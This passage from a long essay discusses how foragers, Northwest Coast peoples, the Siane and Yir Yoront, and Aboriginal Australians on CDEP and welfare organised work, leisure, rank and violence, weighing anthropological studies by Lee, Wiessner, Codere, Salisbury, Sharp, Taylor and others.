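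These ties make it easy to leave a camp. Woodburn cites Lee's finding that about 13% of the Ju/'hoansi moved permanently to another camp each year, while another 35% divided their time equally among two or three camps. Someone bullied by a neighbour could join relatives or exchange partners elsewhere and have the same right to wild food and water as the people already there. Workers in a bad job have similar protection only if they can find another one.

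Those who stay have weapons, since every Ju/'hoan and Hadza man owns arrows that can kill a person. Nobody can protect himself from an ambush while sleeping or hunting alone, and Woodburn thought this danger made men careful about offending each other. In most states the police and army are much better armed than everyone else, so ordinary people can't threaten their rulers in this way.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that humans tend to seek status and power, and that foragers stay equal only because the majority unites against anyone who tries to dominate. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. People first criticise, ridicule or disobey an overbearing man, and may later shun him or drive him out. Thomson and colleagues find that this description fits the Ju/'hoansi and Mbuti better than the Hadza, who rely more on moving away and on each man's fear of the others' arrows.

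The evidence for these customs is broad, but it comes from unusually equal groups. Thomson and colleagues coded 543 passages by anthropologists about the Hadza, the Mbuti, the San and the Okiek, forager-farmers and honey traders in East Africa. They found six kinds of custom that limit inequality, including moving camp, sharing and weak leadership. In their first search, which covered foragers worldwide, they had found more descriptions of rank than of equality. They chose African groups partly because other researchers had considered them the most equal. The study therefore helps explain how the customs work but can't show how common they are.

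Even in these groups equality has limits. Woodburn says his general statements apply only to adult men, although he thinks women in immediate-return societies are far more independent than women elsewhere. Lee points out that Ju/'hoan women provided more of the food than men did. Hadza men, however, reserve the most prized cuts of large animals for initiated males. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) lists seven areas in which people anthropologists call egalitarian are often unequal, including leadership, gender, social connections and number of children. It proposes calling a society egalitarian if most people can secure their own food, status and autonomy, even if they end up with different amounts.

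### Killings where nobody could judge

The Ju/'hoansi did not want to discuss violence when Lee first asked, but they eventually told him about 22 killings and 15 nonfatal fights. Most had happened 20 to 40 years earlier, and some as recently as eight years before he arrived. Twenty-two killings over fifty years in a population of about 1,500 is about 29 per 100,000 people a year, roughly five times the recent American rate. The numbers are small, and a hospital could have saved some of the victims, but the Ju/'hoansi were clearly not the "harmless people" of popular books.

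The Ju/'hoansi tried to prevent killings. They distinguished talking, fighting and deadly fighting, and bystanders tried to calm people at each stage. But they had no court to decide who was at fault after a death, so relatives sometimes took revenge. In one case the community ambushed a man named /Twi, who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility.

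Other egalitarian peoples had similar trouble. In *Homicide among the Gebusi of New Guinea*, Bruce Knauft describes a people with one of the highest homicide rates on record, and finds that their violence resembles in some respects that of the !Kung, the Hadza and several other highly egalitarian groups. Although the Ju/'hoansi had gone to great lengths to avoid having a ruler, Lee reports that many of them welcomed the court that a headman from the neighbouring Tswana people began to hold in their area in 1948.

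### Talk by day and by firelight

Keeping people equal also takes time, and a study of Ju/'hoan conversation gives some idea of how much. In 1974 Polly Wiessner took notes on 174 conversations in two camps in north-western Botswana, which she later analysed in *Embers of Society* (2014). Each conversation involved five to fifteen people and lasted at least 20 to 30 minutes. According to HuffPost's *Did Fire Spark Storytelling?*, 122 took place during the day and 52 at night.

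By day, 34% of the conversations were complaints, criticism and gossip, through which people enforced social norms. Another 31% concerned economic matters such as hunting plans, 16% were joking and 6% were stories. At night, 81% were stories, 7% were complaints, criticism and gossip, and 4% were economic. People gathered around one family's fire and talked about old hunts, marriages, murders, affairs, truck breakdowns and the spirit world. On some nights they sang, and healers danced themselves into trances.

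Wiessner thinks that evenings let people recover from the day's quarrels and feel close to relatives and partners in distant camps. In Jahoda's terms, evenings provided social contact and shared purpose without an employer to organise them. They were also unusual as free time because darkness stopped most work for everyone at once. Wiessner worries that electric light has turned such hours into working time in industrial countries, though she did not test this in her study.

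The study covers only two camps in a single year, and 52 conversations is a small sample. It also leaves out groups of fewer than five people, which may exaggerate how much of the evening went to stories, since storytellers like an audience. But Wiessner took the notes for another purpose, so she is unlikely to have picked conversations to suit her theory. Peaceful Societies, a website at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, reports that she also checked accounts of 60 other foraging societies and found that night was the main time for talk about the supernatural.

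### Nobles and slaves on the Northwest Coast

Foragers on the Northwest Coast had a very different working year. Salmon and eulachon, a small oily fish, swim upriver from the sea each year to spawn. People caught them in huge numbers with traps and nets, then had to clean them and dry or smoke them before they rotted. Hardly anyone could rest during a run, but the stored fish could feed a village for months.

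The Kwakwaka'wakw (called the Kwakiutl in older books) of northern Vancouver Island and the nearby mainland spent much of the winter on ceremonies. They lived in large plank houses, feasted, and performed masked dances that belonged to particular families or secret societies. They had done the work that supported this free time months earlier, in what Woodburn calls a delayed-return economy.

Their work and rewards differed by rank. Nobles inherited titles and the rights that came with them to fishing places, crests, songs and dances. Commoners lived in the nobles' houses and supported the nobles. Slaves ranked below commoners. Most were war captives or their descendants, and owners could sell them, give them away or kill them. In *Slaves, Chiefs and Labour on the Northern Northwest Coast* (2001), Kenneth Ames argues that slaves produced at least some of the wealth on which high status depended.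 Nobles' winter leisure therefore relied partly on forced labour.

Estimates of the enslaved share of the population range from a few percent in some villages to about a quarter in others. They depend largely on counts from the nineteenth century, after the fur trade and new diseases had changed the region, so the share in earlier centuries is uncertain. Archaeologists have not settled the question. Ames traces an elite on the northern coast back at least 3,000 years but says that slavery is much harder to detect in the archaeological record.

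### The potlatch

Nobles confirmed their rank at a potlatch, a ceremony at which a host claimed a title or privilege and gave goods to the guests who witnessed the claim. The potlatch was a form of ceremonial exchange, which the Murngin of Australia also practiced. Kwakwaka'wakw hosts had their gifts counted out in public, which was nearly the reverse of the Ju/'hoan custom that a hunter had to pretend his meat was worthless.

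The anthropologist Helen Codere argued in *Fighting with Property* (1950) that the potlatch became much more competitive after Europeans arrived. The Hudson's Bay Company opened a trading post among the Kwakwaka'wakw in 1849, and furs, wages and later the fish canneries brought in far more goods than people had owned before. Hosts could now give away thousands of blankets instead of hundreds. Meanwhile disease reduced the population from roughly 8,000 in the 1830s to little more than 1,000 in the 1920s.

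The number of titles did not fall with the population. Many titles lost their obvious heirs, and people who could never have claimed a high position before now had the opportunity and the money to try. Rivals answered each other's potlatches with bigger ones, and some destroyed valuable sheets of copper to show how little they cared about the loss. Over the same period the Kwakwaka'wakw stopped making war. They spoke of "fighting with property," and Codere concluded that potlatching had replaced war. ABC BookWorld dates her potlatch period to 1849 to 1921. Canada had banned the ceremony in 1885, and in 1921 the police broke up one of the largest ever held.

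Later scholars have disputed much of this. In *To Make My Name Good* (1967), Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer re-examined the evidence and argued that a potlatch normally confirmed a position the host had already inherited. They said fierce rivalry occurred mainly when two people claimed the same position, and that the writers who described it had made it seem typical. Codere's own 1956 article on the "amiable side" of Kwakwaka'wakw life described play potlatches that people held for fun.

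Her link between potlatches and peace is weaker still. British warships shelled Kwakwaka'wakw villages in the 1850s and 1860s, which gave people a good reason to stop fighting with or without potlatches. R. Brian Ferguson also argues, in *A Reexamination of the Causes of Northwest Coast Warfare* (1984), that groups fought largely over food resources, trade and other material things. If so, potlatches could hardly have replaced war, because a group could not gain control of a salmon river by giving away blankets.

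Some large early potlatches may also have gone unrecorded. Codere began her history in 1792, when George Vancouver made the first known European visit, but outsiders wrote little about Kwakwaka'wakw ceremonies for decades afterwards. Still, the new trade goods and the empty titles are hard to dispute, and Codere's claim that they made rivalry worse is more convincing than her claim about war. As Keynes's account of relative needs would predict, the new wealth did not give the Kwakwaka'wakw enough rank for everyone who wanted it.

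### Why some foragers had nobles

One explanation for the difference between the two peoples is that salmon are easier to monopolise than nuts and antelope. People defend a food source only if the food is worth the trouble of guarding. *Pathways to social inequality* points out that a dense and predictable source is worth defending, since guards have little ground to watch and can count on a large return. A family that controls a good fishing place can let others use it in exchange for labour and loyalty. The same reasoning applies to anything that many people need and a few can control, including the computers that run AI.

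*Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies* (Smith and Codding, 2021) tested this explanation against several others on 89 foraging societies along the Pacific coast of North America. Smith and Codding scored each society's inequality by combining its internal ranking, unequal access to food and whether it had slaves. Their statistical models accounted for shared history and location, because neighbouring and related peoples often resemble each other for historical reasons.

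Societies that relied on and owned concentrated water resources, mainly salmon, were more unequal than those that relied on wild plants. Population pressure, group size and warfare explained little or none of the variation. In *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, the same researchers review six explanations, including food surplus and storage, and find robust support only for control of dense, predictable resources. By their account, plenty of stored food divides people into nobles and commoners only if some of them can keep the rest away from the source.

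This is the best evidence available on the question, but it doesn't explain the timing. Smith and Codding acknowledged in 2023 that people on the coast had fished for salmon long before hereditary inequality developed. Good fishing places may have made nobles possible, but something else must have changed before nobles appeared.

The Ju/'hoansi are a puzzle for the theory too. A permanent waterhole in the Kalahari is about as concentrated and defensible as a resource can be, and each one had recognised owners. Yet in practice the owners could not refuse water to a visitor who had relatives there and behaved politely. They may have had good reasons to share, since rain falls unevenly in the region and they could easily need another group's water the next year. The Okiek are an intermediate case. Their families inherited beehives and rights to the honey in particular stretches of forest, and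 they had fewer levelling customs than the other three African groups, but they had no chiefs.

David Graeber and David Wengrow give politics a larger role. In *‘Many seasons ago’* (2018) they compare the Northwest Coast with northern California, where peoples such as the Yurok and Hupa lived beside rivers full of salmon but relied heavily on acorns and mostly rejected slavery. Graeber and Wengrow think these peoples had seen slavery among their northern neighbours and knowingly rejected it. They cite a story from the area between the two regions in which newcomers enslave an older people and grow fat and lazy on their labour, until the enslaved people escape after a feast. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) they extend the argument to cultures in general, which they call "structures of refusal" that people build partly by declining to live as their neighbours do.

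Their argument exposes a weakness in the statistical evidence. Smith and Codding measured how much people relied on salmon, not just how much was available. If the Californians preferred acorns partly because they disliked the society that went with salmon, their diet was a result of their politics as well as a cause. But acorns also had a practical advantage. Salmon needs most of its processing before storage, so the catch creates a sudden demand for labour, which slaves could supply, and thieves can take food that is ready to eat. Acorns need most of their processing just before people eat them.

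Graeber and Wengrow have more trouble explaining the pattern along the whole coast. If peoples were free to choose any political system, unequal societies should not have been so concentrated where people relied on salmon. A story about slavery is also weak evidence that a whole people once considered slavery and rejected it. Most likely, control of rich fishing places made a nobility possible, while politics affected how people used that opportunity. Even the Yurok, who kept few slaves, had rich and poor families, and individuals owned the best fishing places.

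## What two peoples did with the time that steel axes saved

With a steel axe, a man can clear land for a garden in about a third of the time it takes with a stone one. He gets the same food for less work, a small version of what Keynes expected from machines. In most places steel arrived together with settlers, soldiers and missionaries, and nobody can separate the effects of the tool from those of conquest. Two peoples came closer to getting the tool on its own. The Siane, who grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs in the highlands of New Guinea, had about twelve years to adapt to steel before a colonial government reached them. The Yir Yoront, foragers on Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia, got steel axes mainly from a mission to the south while they still lived on their own land.

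### How Siane men spent their days

The Siane had only stone tools when white explorers first walked through their territory in 1933. Most had no direct dealings with Europeans until 1945, but steel axes reached them through neighbours who lived near airstrips and missions. Salisbury-Rowswell (1957), in *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea*, reconstructed these events from fieldwork in 1952 and 1953, older people's memories, and tribes further south that still used stone.

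The Siane kept three kinds of goods separate. They called everyday food "things of no account" and shared it within the clan without tracking who owed what. Friends in different villages exchanged luxuries such as tobacco, salt and nuts. Clans paid each other in valuables, mainly shells, plumes and pigs, at public ceremonies for weddings and peacemaking. People thought anyone who gave a shell for food must be mad or bewitched. A man therefore could not normally gain rank by growing extra sweet potatoes and trading them, but he could decide how to spend his time.

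Salisbury-Rowswell estimated how men divided it before and after steel:

| Share of men's time (%) | Stone axes | Steel axes, 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence work | 80 | 50 |
| Ceremonial exchange | 5 | 18 |
| Luxury activities, mainly visiting friends | 5 | 6 |
| New activities | 0 | 17 |
| Sickness | 10 | 10 |

The 1953 column, which adds up to 101 because of rounding, is the only one he measured, and he measured it roughly. He chose twelve men to represent a village of about ninety men and youths, and over nine weeks he followed them three at a time without telling them. He counted in days and half-days, so the figures are shares of days and aren't comparable with Lee's hours for the Ju/'hoansi. He had no separate category for rest, and he recorded the time youths spent idle at home as subsistence work.

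He estimated the earlier column by working backwards from the later one. Informants told him that clearing and fencing a garden had taken three or four times as long with stone, so a job that now took 10 to 15 days had taken 30 to 45. Men needed a new garden every three or four months. On those figures, steel saved them roughly a quarter of their days on gardens alone, and faster house-building and other axe work could account for the rest of the 30 points. He then assumed that sickness and visiting had hardly changed and assigned most of the remaining time to ceremonies, which is how he arrived at 5% for ceremonial exchange. If his informants exaggerated how slow stone axes were, steel saved less time than he thought, and ceremonies already took more than 5% of men's time before steel arrived.

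Their memories of weddings do support him. They said that before Europeans came, only close relatives and one or two leading men went to a wedding. By 1953, whole villages went.

His conclusion that women's work did not change has weaker support, because he kept no systematic record of women's days. He estimated that they spent 80% of their time on subsistence in 1953 and assumed the same for the stone period, because women had no new tools and the gardens had barely grown. But the men's bigger ceremonies required more pigs, and women looked after them. Salisbury-Rowswell expected that herds had grown, and he heard that people were building more pig houses, though he had no direct evidence. If he was right, the men's use of their new freedom made extra work for women.

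New activities took up more of the men's freed time than anything else. Of the 17 points, 10 were work for the government, 4 were football and 3 were church services. Men had little choice about much of the government work. For example, the law required them to carry the baggage of passing patrols without pay. Even if all the government work counts as required, the required share of a man's time still fell from about 80% to 60%. These new activities began with or after direct colonial contact, so we can't learn from them what men did with their time before 1945.

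The share of time spent on ceremonial exchange rose by 13 percentage points, while the share spent on luxury visiting barely increased. The 1953 figure for ceremonial exchange includes 4% for court cases, and the estimate for the stone period includes fighting, which the government had stopped by 1953.

### Shells, pigs and war

Siane men already had enough food, so they cleared only slightly more land after they got steel axes. Salisbury-Rowswell thought their new wealth went first into contests for power, then into comfort, and would finally raise the accepted standard of living.

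The contests began with an inflation in shells. Peoples near the European airstrips and missions got shells and steel axes first, and used them to pay for brides and pigs. Villages a little further out gave up women and pigs for these valuables, which they could then offer to villages further out still. The Siane bride-price rose steadily from two or three broken pieces of gold-lip shell and a few other items. The first explorers bought pigs for a few small shells, but later travellers could not buy one even with a steel axe or a large gold-lip shell.

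He had no direct evidence of how the inflation spread, and offered this village-by-village account as the simplest reconstruction. But he saw something similar in 1953. Siane men took axes and beads to peoples in the far south-west, who had met few Europeans, and came back with pigs and chickens. By August they were complaining that the southerners had learned what a chicken was worth.

Inflation strengthened the "big men", leaders who won influence by organising payments and giving generously. A young man whose wife raised pigs could once repay fairly quickly what others had contributed to his bride-price. When payments rose, a few pigs were worth little by comparison, and the new valuables went to men who already took part in many exchanges. Salisbury-Rowswell compares these men to the entrepreneurs of the Industrial Revolution, except that they produced nothing. In his 1953 records they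 spent no more of their days on ceremonies than ordinary men did, and their advantage came from how much wealth passed through their hands.

The axes themselves spread much more evenly. A big man needed only one to work with, and less important men had the right to borrow any he was not using. Soon nearly every man had his own. The Siane still became less equal, because a man's rank depended on shells and pigs.

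The Siane also fought more. Between 1938 and 1945, men in one central valley fought three large wars, burning villages and driving whole clans into exile. Salisbury-Rowswell heard of only four burnings in the previous 25 years, each in a war between just two clans. He did not claim his list was complete, and people may remember recent wars better than old ones. Still, he doubted the Siane could have kept their gardens going if they had always fought on this scale.

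More free time made longer wars possible, but it was not the only cause. Bigger ceremonies made pigs more valuable, and men increasingly fought over stolen ones. In late 1944, as the losers of earlier wars were seeking revenge, a dysentery epidemic killed up to a fifth of the men in some villages. The Siane blamed such deaths on sorcery, and Salisbury-Rowswell could not tell how much of the last fighting was revenge for them. He does show that the Siane both gave more and fought more, whereas Codere thought that giving had replaced war in the potlatch.

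Leaders of some groups outside the fighting finally asked the Europeans to arbitrate, much as many Ju/'hoansi welcomed a Tswana headman's court. An Australian military patrol came, burned the weapons it found, handed out shells for pigs and held a feast for all sides. Regular government patrols began with this visit.

Salisbury-Rowswell nevertheless describes the years before 1945 as a time of gradual change, in which the Siane showed none of the signs of breakdown seen among other highland peoples. Some of their neighbours joined a cult whose prophet promised that stones would turn into shells and sticks into rifles, and the Siane laughed at them. Salisbury-Rowswell is right that the Siane fitted steel and shells into their existing customs, but the description is generous, because they were burning each other's villages during this period.

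### From power to comfort

The anthropologist Richard Salisbury drew his evidence for the move from power to comfort mostly from an experiment, which he reported in his 1962 book *From Stone to Steel*. For ten months from December 1952, he was the only source of European goods in an area with about 15,000 people. He paid for food and help with whatever goods people chose, at fixed prices, and recorded their choices.

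In early January 1953, the clan living nearest to him took valuables, such as beads, in 65% of their transactions and luxuries in only 7%. By the spring, valuables had fallen to 24% and luxuries had risen to 32%. Over the following months, luxuries fell to 26%, while people took durable European goods and cash more often. Some saved the cash for large purchases at trade stores. Men who had worked on the coast changed their choices first, followed by youths and then older men. The women took mostly valuables and cash throughout. Clans that had met few Europeans started with the same demand for valuables and changed more slowly, if at all.

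The order was consistent across several clans, but the amounts were tiny. In most clans, demand moved away from valuables after the whole group had acquired about thirty shillings' worth, roughly what one large gold-lip shell cost at a coastal store. That can hardly have satisfied a clan's desire for power. A more likely reason, which Salisbury-Rowswell himself suggests, is that valuables at his fixed prices no longer brought enough prestige to be worth taking.

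People kept competing for power after they started to want comforts. In 1953, men still spent 18% of their time on ceremonial exchange and court cases. Young men went to the coast for eighteen months of contract labour and earned at least £13 10s. One nineteen-year-old came home with goods worth about £12 and gave away more than half of them, mostly to village leaders and the heads of lineages.

The final step, to a higher accepted standard of living, was largely a forecast. Salisbury-Rowswell thought that luxuries become necessities once everybody expects them, and that the Siane would then have to invest in new kinds of production to supply them. They had hardly begun to do so when he left. He found a more complete example in Raymond Firth's history of the Maori of New Zealand. The Maori first wanted European goods for ceremonial exchange, and guns, which they used to fight more wars. From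 about 1840 they bought clothes and tobacco, and by 1849 they had built many flour mills. Then they lost much of their land and went to war over it, so this example doesn't show a people settling into a higher standard of living either.

People in eastern Melanesia used the time differently. Salisbury-Rowswell cites Cyril Belshaw's finding that they also produced the same amount in less time after they got steel, but spent much of the time they saved on leisure, gossip and social life. The Siane are good evidence that easier work can intensify rivalry, in line with what Keynes wrote about relative needs, but not that it always does.

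### Sharp's prediction for the Yir Yoront

The Yir Yoront seem to have rested more in the time they saved. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who spent 29 months with them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935, thought they slept through most of it, though this was an impression and not based on a count of days. The saved time matters little to the argument of *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (Sharp, 1952), which is about who owned the axes.

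In setting out the argument, Taylor (1984) explains in *Of acts and axes* that older men had made and owned all the stone axes. The stone came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south, through a chain of trading partners who exchanged it for spears barbed with stingray spines. Much of this trade took place at large ceremonies. Women, children and young men needed axes for everyday tasks and had to borrow them from older male relatives, and each loan reminded both people of their places in the family.

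The missionaries sold steel axes in their store, paid workers with them and gave them away at festivals. Women, young men and even some children got them. Older men distrusted the missionaries and often got none, so they had to borrow from people who used to borrow from them. They also needed trading partners less, which gave them less reason to go to the ceremonies. Everyone came to depend on white bosses, who had more control over whole groups of people than any Yir Yoront had ever had.

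Sharp expected the damage to reach religion. Each clan had totems, which were animals, objects and events that myths linked to the clan and its land. The stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. The steel axe might belong there too, since it was an axe, or it might belong to the Ghost clan, which already had Europeans and many of their goods among its totems. Sharp did not believe the Yir Yoront could settle such questions for all the new things reaching them. He saw their clans, land and totems as parts of one rigid system that could absorb small changes but would break under large ones. He predicted that they would give up their totemic beliefs entirely and become anxious or apathetic, and that missionaries could then help them build a new religion.

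### What Taylor found

John Taylor read the paper as a student and went to see what had happened. He began fieldwork in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglican missionaries had founded thirty years earlier. The mission's records suggested that Christianity had replaced the old beliefs, as Sharp had expected. The superintendent recorded 4,824 communions in 1962, and by 1967 nearly half of the couples had married in church.

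The state government took over the settlement in 1967, and church attendance soon fell steeply. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that children and adults could name their main totems without hesitation. When he mapped the sites of the mythical events, he could match them to maps Sharp had drawn in the 1930s. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them.

The people at Edward River differed somewhat from those in Sharp's paper. Most of the Yir Yoront who had lived in the bush moved to Kowanyama, an older mission about 65 kilometres to the south, and the majority at Edward River were their neighbours, the Thaayorre, and speakers of other languages. Taylor answers that Sharp had worked with several of these groups and used the name Yir Yoront for convenience. That is a fair reply about religion, because Sharp thought the groups had the same kind of totemic system, but it helps less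 with axes. Taylor mentions axe ownership only in passing, gives no count, and doesn't explain how the men regained control of the axes, if they had ever lost it.

People had dealt with the new things by adding to their myths. By 1969, one clan's long story about how spear fighting began had a new opening, in which God tries to teach the Old People to read, they find it too hard, and he takes back the pencils and guns and leaves them their spears. In another myth, two brothers set fire to a shelter full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor heard, those who jumped out first and escaped the flames became white people, and those who burned became Aborigines. Taylor thinks this part was added later, because the story makes sense without it. Many people also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a figure in their own myths who lived in the sky.

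They also did not think their own myths had to explain everything. They assumed that other peoples had "stories" (their English word for totems and the myths behind them), and that Europeans had stories for European things. When alcohol caused trouble, people would say that they did not have the story for it and did not yet know how to use it. A friend of Taylor's who visited Brisbane in 1971 was puzzled by the size of the buildings until they drove over an enormous steel bridge and Taylor told him it was called the Story Bridge, after a man named Story. The friend decided that the bridge must have grown out of the ground like a mangrove.

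They invented ceremonies too. Before the mission, people abandoned a shelter after someone died in it, and they kept doing so while the mission's houses were made of palm thatch. They could not abandon the prefabricated houses that the government built after a cyclone in 1964, so they developed the "house opening". Relatives wept and banged on the walls, and dancers performed in the style of Torres Strait Islanders and acted out episodes from the old myths. Another family could then move in.

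### Why Sharp was wrong

Taylor traces the mistake to Sharp's list of more than 220 totems, including stars, blood vessels, marriage and shame, for a single clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the whole system would have had about 5,000 totems and covered nearly everything in the world. An object without a place in such a system would be a serious problem. But when Taylor tried to collect similar lists 35 years later, his were far shorter. Sharp himself had noted in his 1937 thesis that hunting, walking, happiness and much else belonged to no clan.

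On Taylor's reading, a totem is a label for a mythical episode set at a particular place. A clan could justify its claim to the land by owning the myth. A steel axe did not threaten that claim, so nobody needed to find a clan for it. The anxiety Sharp saw was real, but Taylor thinks people were worried about getting a regular supply of European goods. They solved the problem by inviting missionaries to live among them.

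This explanation fits what happened later, but Taylor did not ask the clan with the 220 totems for a new list, so he couldn't say whether the clan had been unusual from the start or whether people had since forgotten totems. The evidence that the beliefs survived is much stronger than the evidence for his explanation of why they did.

Some of what Sharp feared did happen. People at Edward River held their last initiation ceremony in 1946. They also gave up the rites meant to keep animals and plants plentiful, since most of their food now came from the store. By 1988 Taylor was describing widespread drunkenness, rape, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in a killing. He did not try to explain these troubles in that paper, and steel axes are an unlikely cause half a century after they arrived. But people can evidently keep their beliefs while their community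 becomes violent. Sharp had expected the beliefs and the community to fail together because he thought everything in the society depended on everything else.

### Who handed out the axes

Steel axes had opposite effects on rank in the two places, at least at first. Among the Siane, steel and shells came through exchanges that leading men already controlled, and those men became more powerful. On Cape York, missionaries gave axes to whomever they thought deserving, and older men lost some of their hold over women and the young. Knowing how much labour a steel axe saves would not have been enough to predict either result.

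Elsewhere the supplier mattered even more. Once people had used iron, they would not go back to stone, so whoever could supply it had power over them. *The Revolution of the Ax*, an essay on the Indians of South America, describes how the Mojos of eastern Bolivia, who had been peaceful farmers, hunted slaves for the Spanish to earn axes and knives. The Conibo of the Ucayali river wanted a monopoly, and threatened to kill their missionary if he went on giving tools to others.

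Sharp's worry about white bosses has therefore proved more accurate than his prediction about religion. The people of Edward River wanted European goods and accepted European managers along with them. By the 1970s they had wages and welfare payments and had kept most of their old beliefs, but Taylor found that they still needed outsiders to run the settlement.

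## Foraging peoples moved onto rations and welfare payments

Edward River was one of many Australian settlements where former foragers came to live on food and money from outside. After they stopped foraging, most of them spent decades working hard for others before they received payments that required no work.

From the nineteenth century, officials, missionaries and cattle owners gave Aboriginal people flour, tea, sugar and tobacco, often in return for labour. *Indigenous Participation in Australian Economies* (Keen, 2010) reviews historical research on Aboriginal people who cleared land, herded cattle, worked in the pearling industry and served in settlers' houses. Many cattle workers still lived on their ancestral land, though somebody else now owned it.

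Government settlements also depended on labour. AIATSIS's *Remembering the Future* describes the founding of one in the northern Tanami Desert for the Warlpiri, a desert people of central Australia. The work included building houses, digging lavatories, carting firewood, clearing an airstrip and butchering cattle, and the regime also aimed to make the Warlpiri disciplined and "work-ready". People like the Warlpiri had lost their land and independence long before the work ran out.

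### Sit-down money and a fifteen-hour week

In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that from December 1968 Aboriginal cattle workers in the Northern Territory must receive the award wage, the legal minimum for their industry. Station owners who had paid largely in rations cut their workforces, partly because of the ruling and partly because fences, trucks and helicopters already let them manage cattle with fewer people. Many families left the stations for missions, settlements and camps on the edges of towns.

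Unemployment benefit reached remote communities during the 1970s. People called it "sit-down money" because they got it for doing nothing. Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory had gained the legal right to drink in 1964. Equal wages, lost jobs, regular cash and legal alcohol all came within about fifteen years, so it is very hard to blame any one of them for what followed.

In 1977 the government introduced the Community Development Employment Projects scheme (CDEP) as an alternative to unemployment benefit. According to *Better than Welfare?* (Jordan, ed., 2016), officials estimated what the members of a community would have received in benefit, added money for equipment and administration, and gave the total to a local Indigenous organisation. The organisation used the money to employ people, usually for 15 hours a week at award rates. They could work longer for more pay if the organisation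 had earned the money to pay them. At remote outstations with no jobs to offer, it could pay people without making them do pointless tasks.

Australia's Community Development Employment Projects (CDEP) scheme ran a fifteen-hour work week, the length Keynes proposed, on a large scale for decades. At its peak in 2003, the scheme employed more than 35,000 people, about a third of all Indigenous Australians with jobs.

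Boyd Hunter, an economist writing in Jordan's book, compared participants with other Indigenous people in a 2008 national survey, adjusting for differences such as education and location. His estimates work out as follows:

| Share of people (%) | Unemployed | In CDEP | In other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 21.1 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| Victim of violence or threats | 29.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| Fair or poor health | 25.0 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
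| Low-income household | 65.5 | 38.9 | 9.5 |

Participants did somewhat better than the unemployed and worse than people in ordinary jobs. Hunter warns that healthier and steadier people may have been more likely to join the scheme. Participants also had more money than the unemployed, and this was by far the largest difference, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the work or the income helped them.

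A survey from the 1990s gives little support to critics who called CDEP "pretend work" that kept people out of real jobs. About 31% of CDEP participants had an ordinary job 15 months later, compared with 22% of unemployed men and 18% of unemployed women. But the survey included only 90 participants, all within reach of a town, and most remote communities had few jobs to move into.

Administrative changes did much to end the scheme. Will Sanders, another contributor to the book, traces how officials gradually came to treat its workers as welfare recipients. In 1999 the welfare agency began registering them to pay them a supplement of $20 a fortnight. In 2004 the employment department took over the scheme and began to regard them as jobseekers. In 2007, after a report on child abuse in remote communities, the government moved to control how people in the Northern Territory spent their welfare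 payments. The minister, Mal Brough, then found he couldn't control CDEP payments because they were wages, and the government abolished the scheme in parts of the Territory. The next government restored it there, but from July 2009 it put new participants on ordinary benefits. The last of CDEP closed in 2015.

Its replacement, the Community Development Programme, required many people to do five hours of activities a day, five days a week, for a welfare payment. Those who missed activities or appointments lost income. The government made the activities voluntary in 2021. Brennan (2025) reports in *Providers announced for new remote employment service* that a lawsuit challenged the programme as "discriminatory and unjust".

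A new Remote Australia Employment Service took over on 1 November 2025, with about 40,000 jobseekers. It offers training and help with finding work. Services Australia's *The new Remote Australia Employment Service (RAES) starts 1 November* (2025) says people may also volunteer for local projects. NIAA's *Remote Australia Employment Service* (2025) describes a separate programme meant to create 3,000 jobs by 2027. That is about one job for every thirteen people on the service, and less than a tenth of the number CDEP provided at its peak.

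### What the Warlpiri meant by "boring"

The anthropologist Yasmine Musharbash studied boredom at Yuendumu, a Warlpiri settlement north-west of Alice Springs that she has visited since 1994. According to Live Science's *Boredom*, she was surprised at how few situations people there found boring. Her finding is some evidence against the idea that life without a job is bad because it leaves people with nothing to do.

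The Warlpiri had no word for boredom and borrowed the English one. They used it to describe situations with too few people in them, and never said "I am bored". A long drive was boring alone but not in a full car. If the car broke down in the desert, the passengers could walk around together and look at the country. In Jahoda's terms, they were complaining about a lack of social contact rather than a lack of activity.

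In *Boredom, time, and modernity* (2007), Musharbash argues that boredom at Yuendumu arose when Warlpiri ideas about time and personhood met the routines of a colonial settlement. Many scholars link European boredom to the eighteenth century and the changes that made modern life, but she rejects the conclusion some draw from this, that other peoples became bored by becoming Western. In a BBC article that also appears on Vocal as *What can different cultures teach about boredom?*, she describes boredom as what happens "when you rub up against time", and says that school bells and working hours turned time into a "straitjacket". People who sleep when they are tired and hunt when they feel like it have no empty time to fill before the next appointment.

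Jahoda counted a timetable among the benefits of a job, whereas Musharbash describes one as a burden. Both may be right, perhaps because people come to need a timetable partly by growing up with one. Jahoda's villagers had lived by the clock since childhood, while the Warlpiri had other people's hours imposed on them. The younger generations at Yuendumu, who have adopted more European routines, are also more familiar with boredom than their elders.

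Nobody can check whether the Warlpiri felt bored before they had a word for it, and an account of what the word means doesn't show how often people feel bored. Boredom that comes from loneliness or living by the clock can still do harm. Musharbash thinks people everywhere tend to kill time destructively, with drink, drugs, gambling, food or television. The Ngyiampaa, an Aboriginal people of New South Wales, define boredom differently, in terms of control. They say it usually arises "when we cannot do what we want to do", according to *Ngyiampaa non compliance with boring Medicare cards*.

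### Pearson and Altman on what did the harm

By the 1980s and 1990s many remote communities had severe problems with drinking and violence, as Taylor found at Edward River. Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer and political leader from Cape York, blamed "passive welfare", meaning payments made with nothing required in return. In a passage from 2000 that Keen quotes, Pearson calls both foraging and the market "real" economies, because foragers who don't work starve and workers who don't work don't get paid. He argues that his people lost their place in the real economy after they won equal rights and equal pay, and that welfare then undermined their traditional values and relationships because it required no responsibility or reciprocity.

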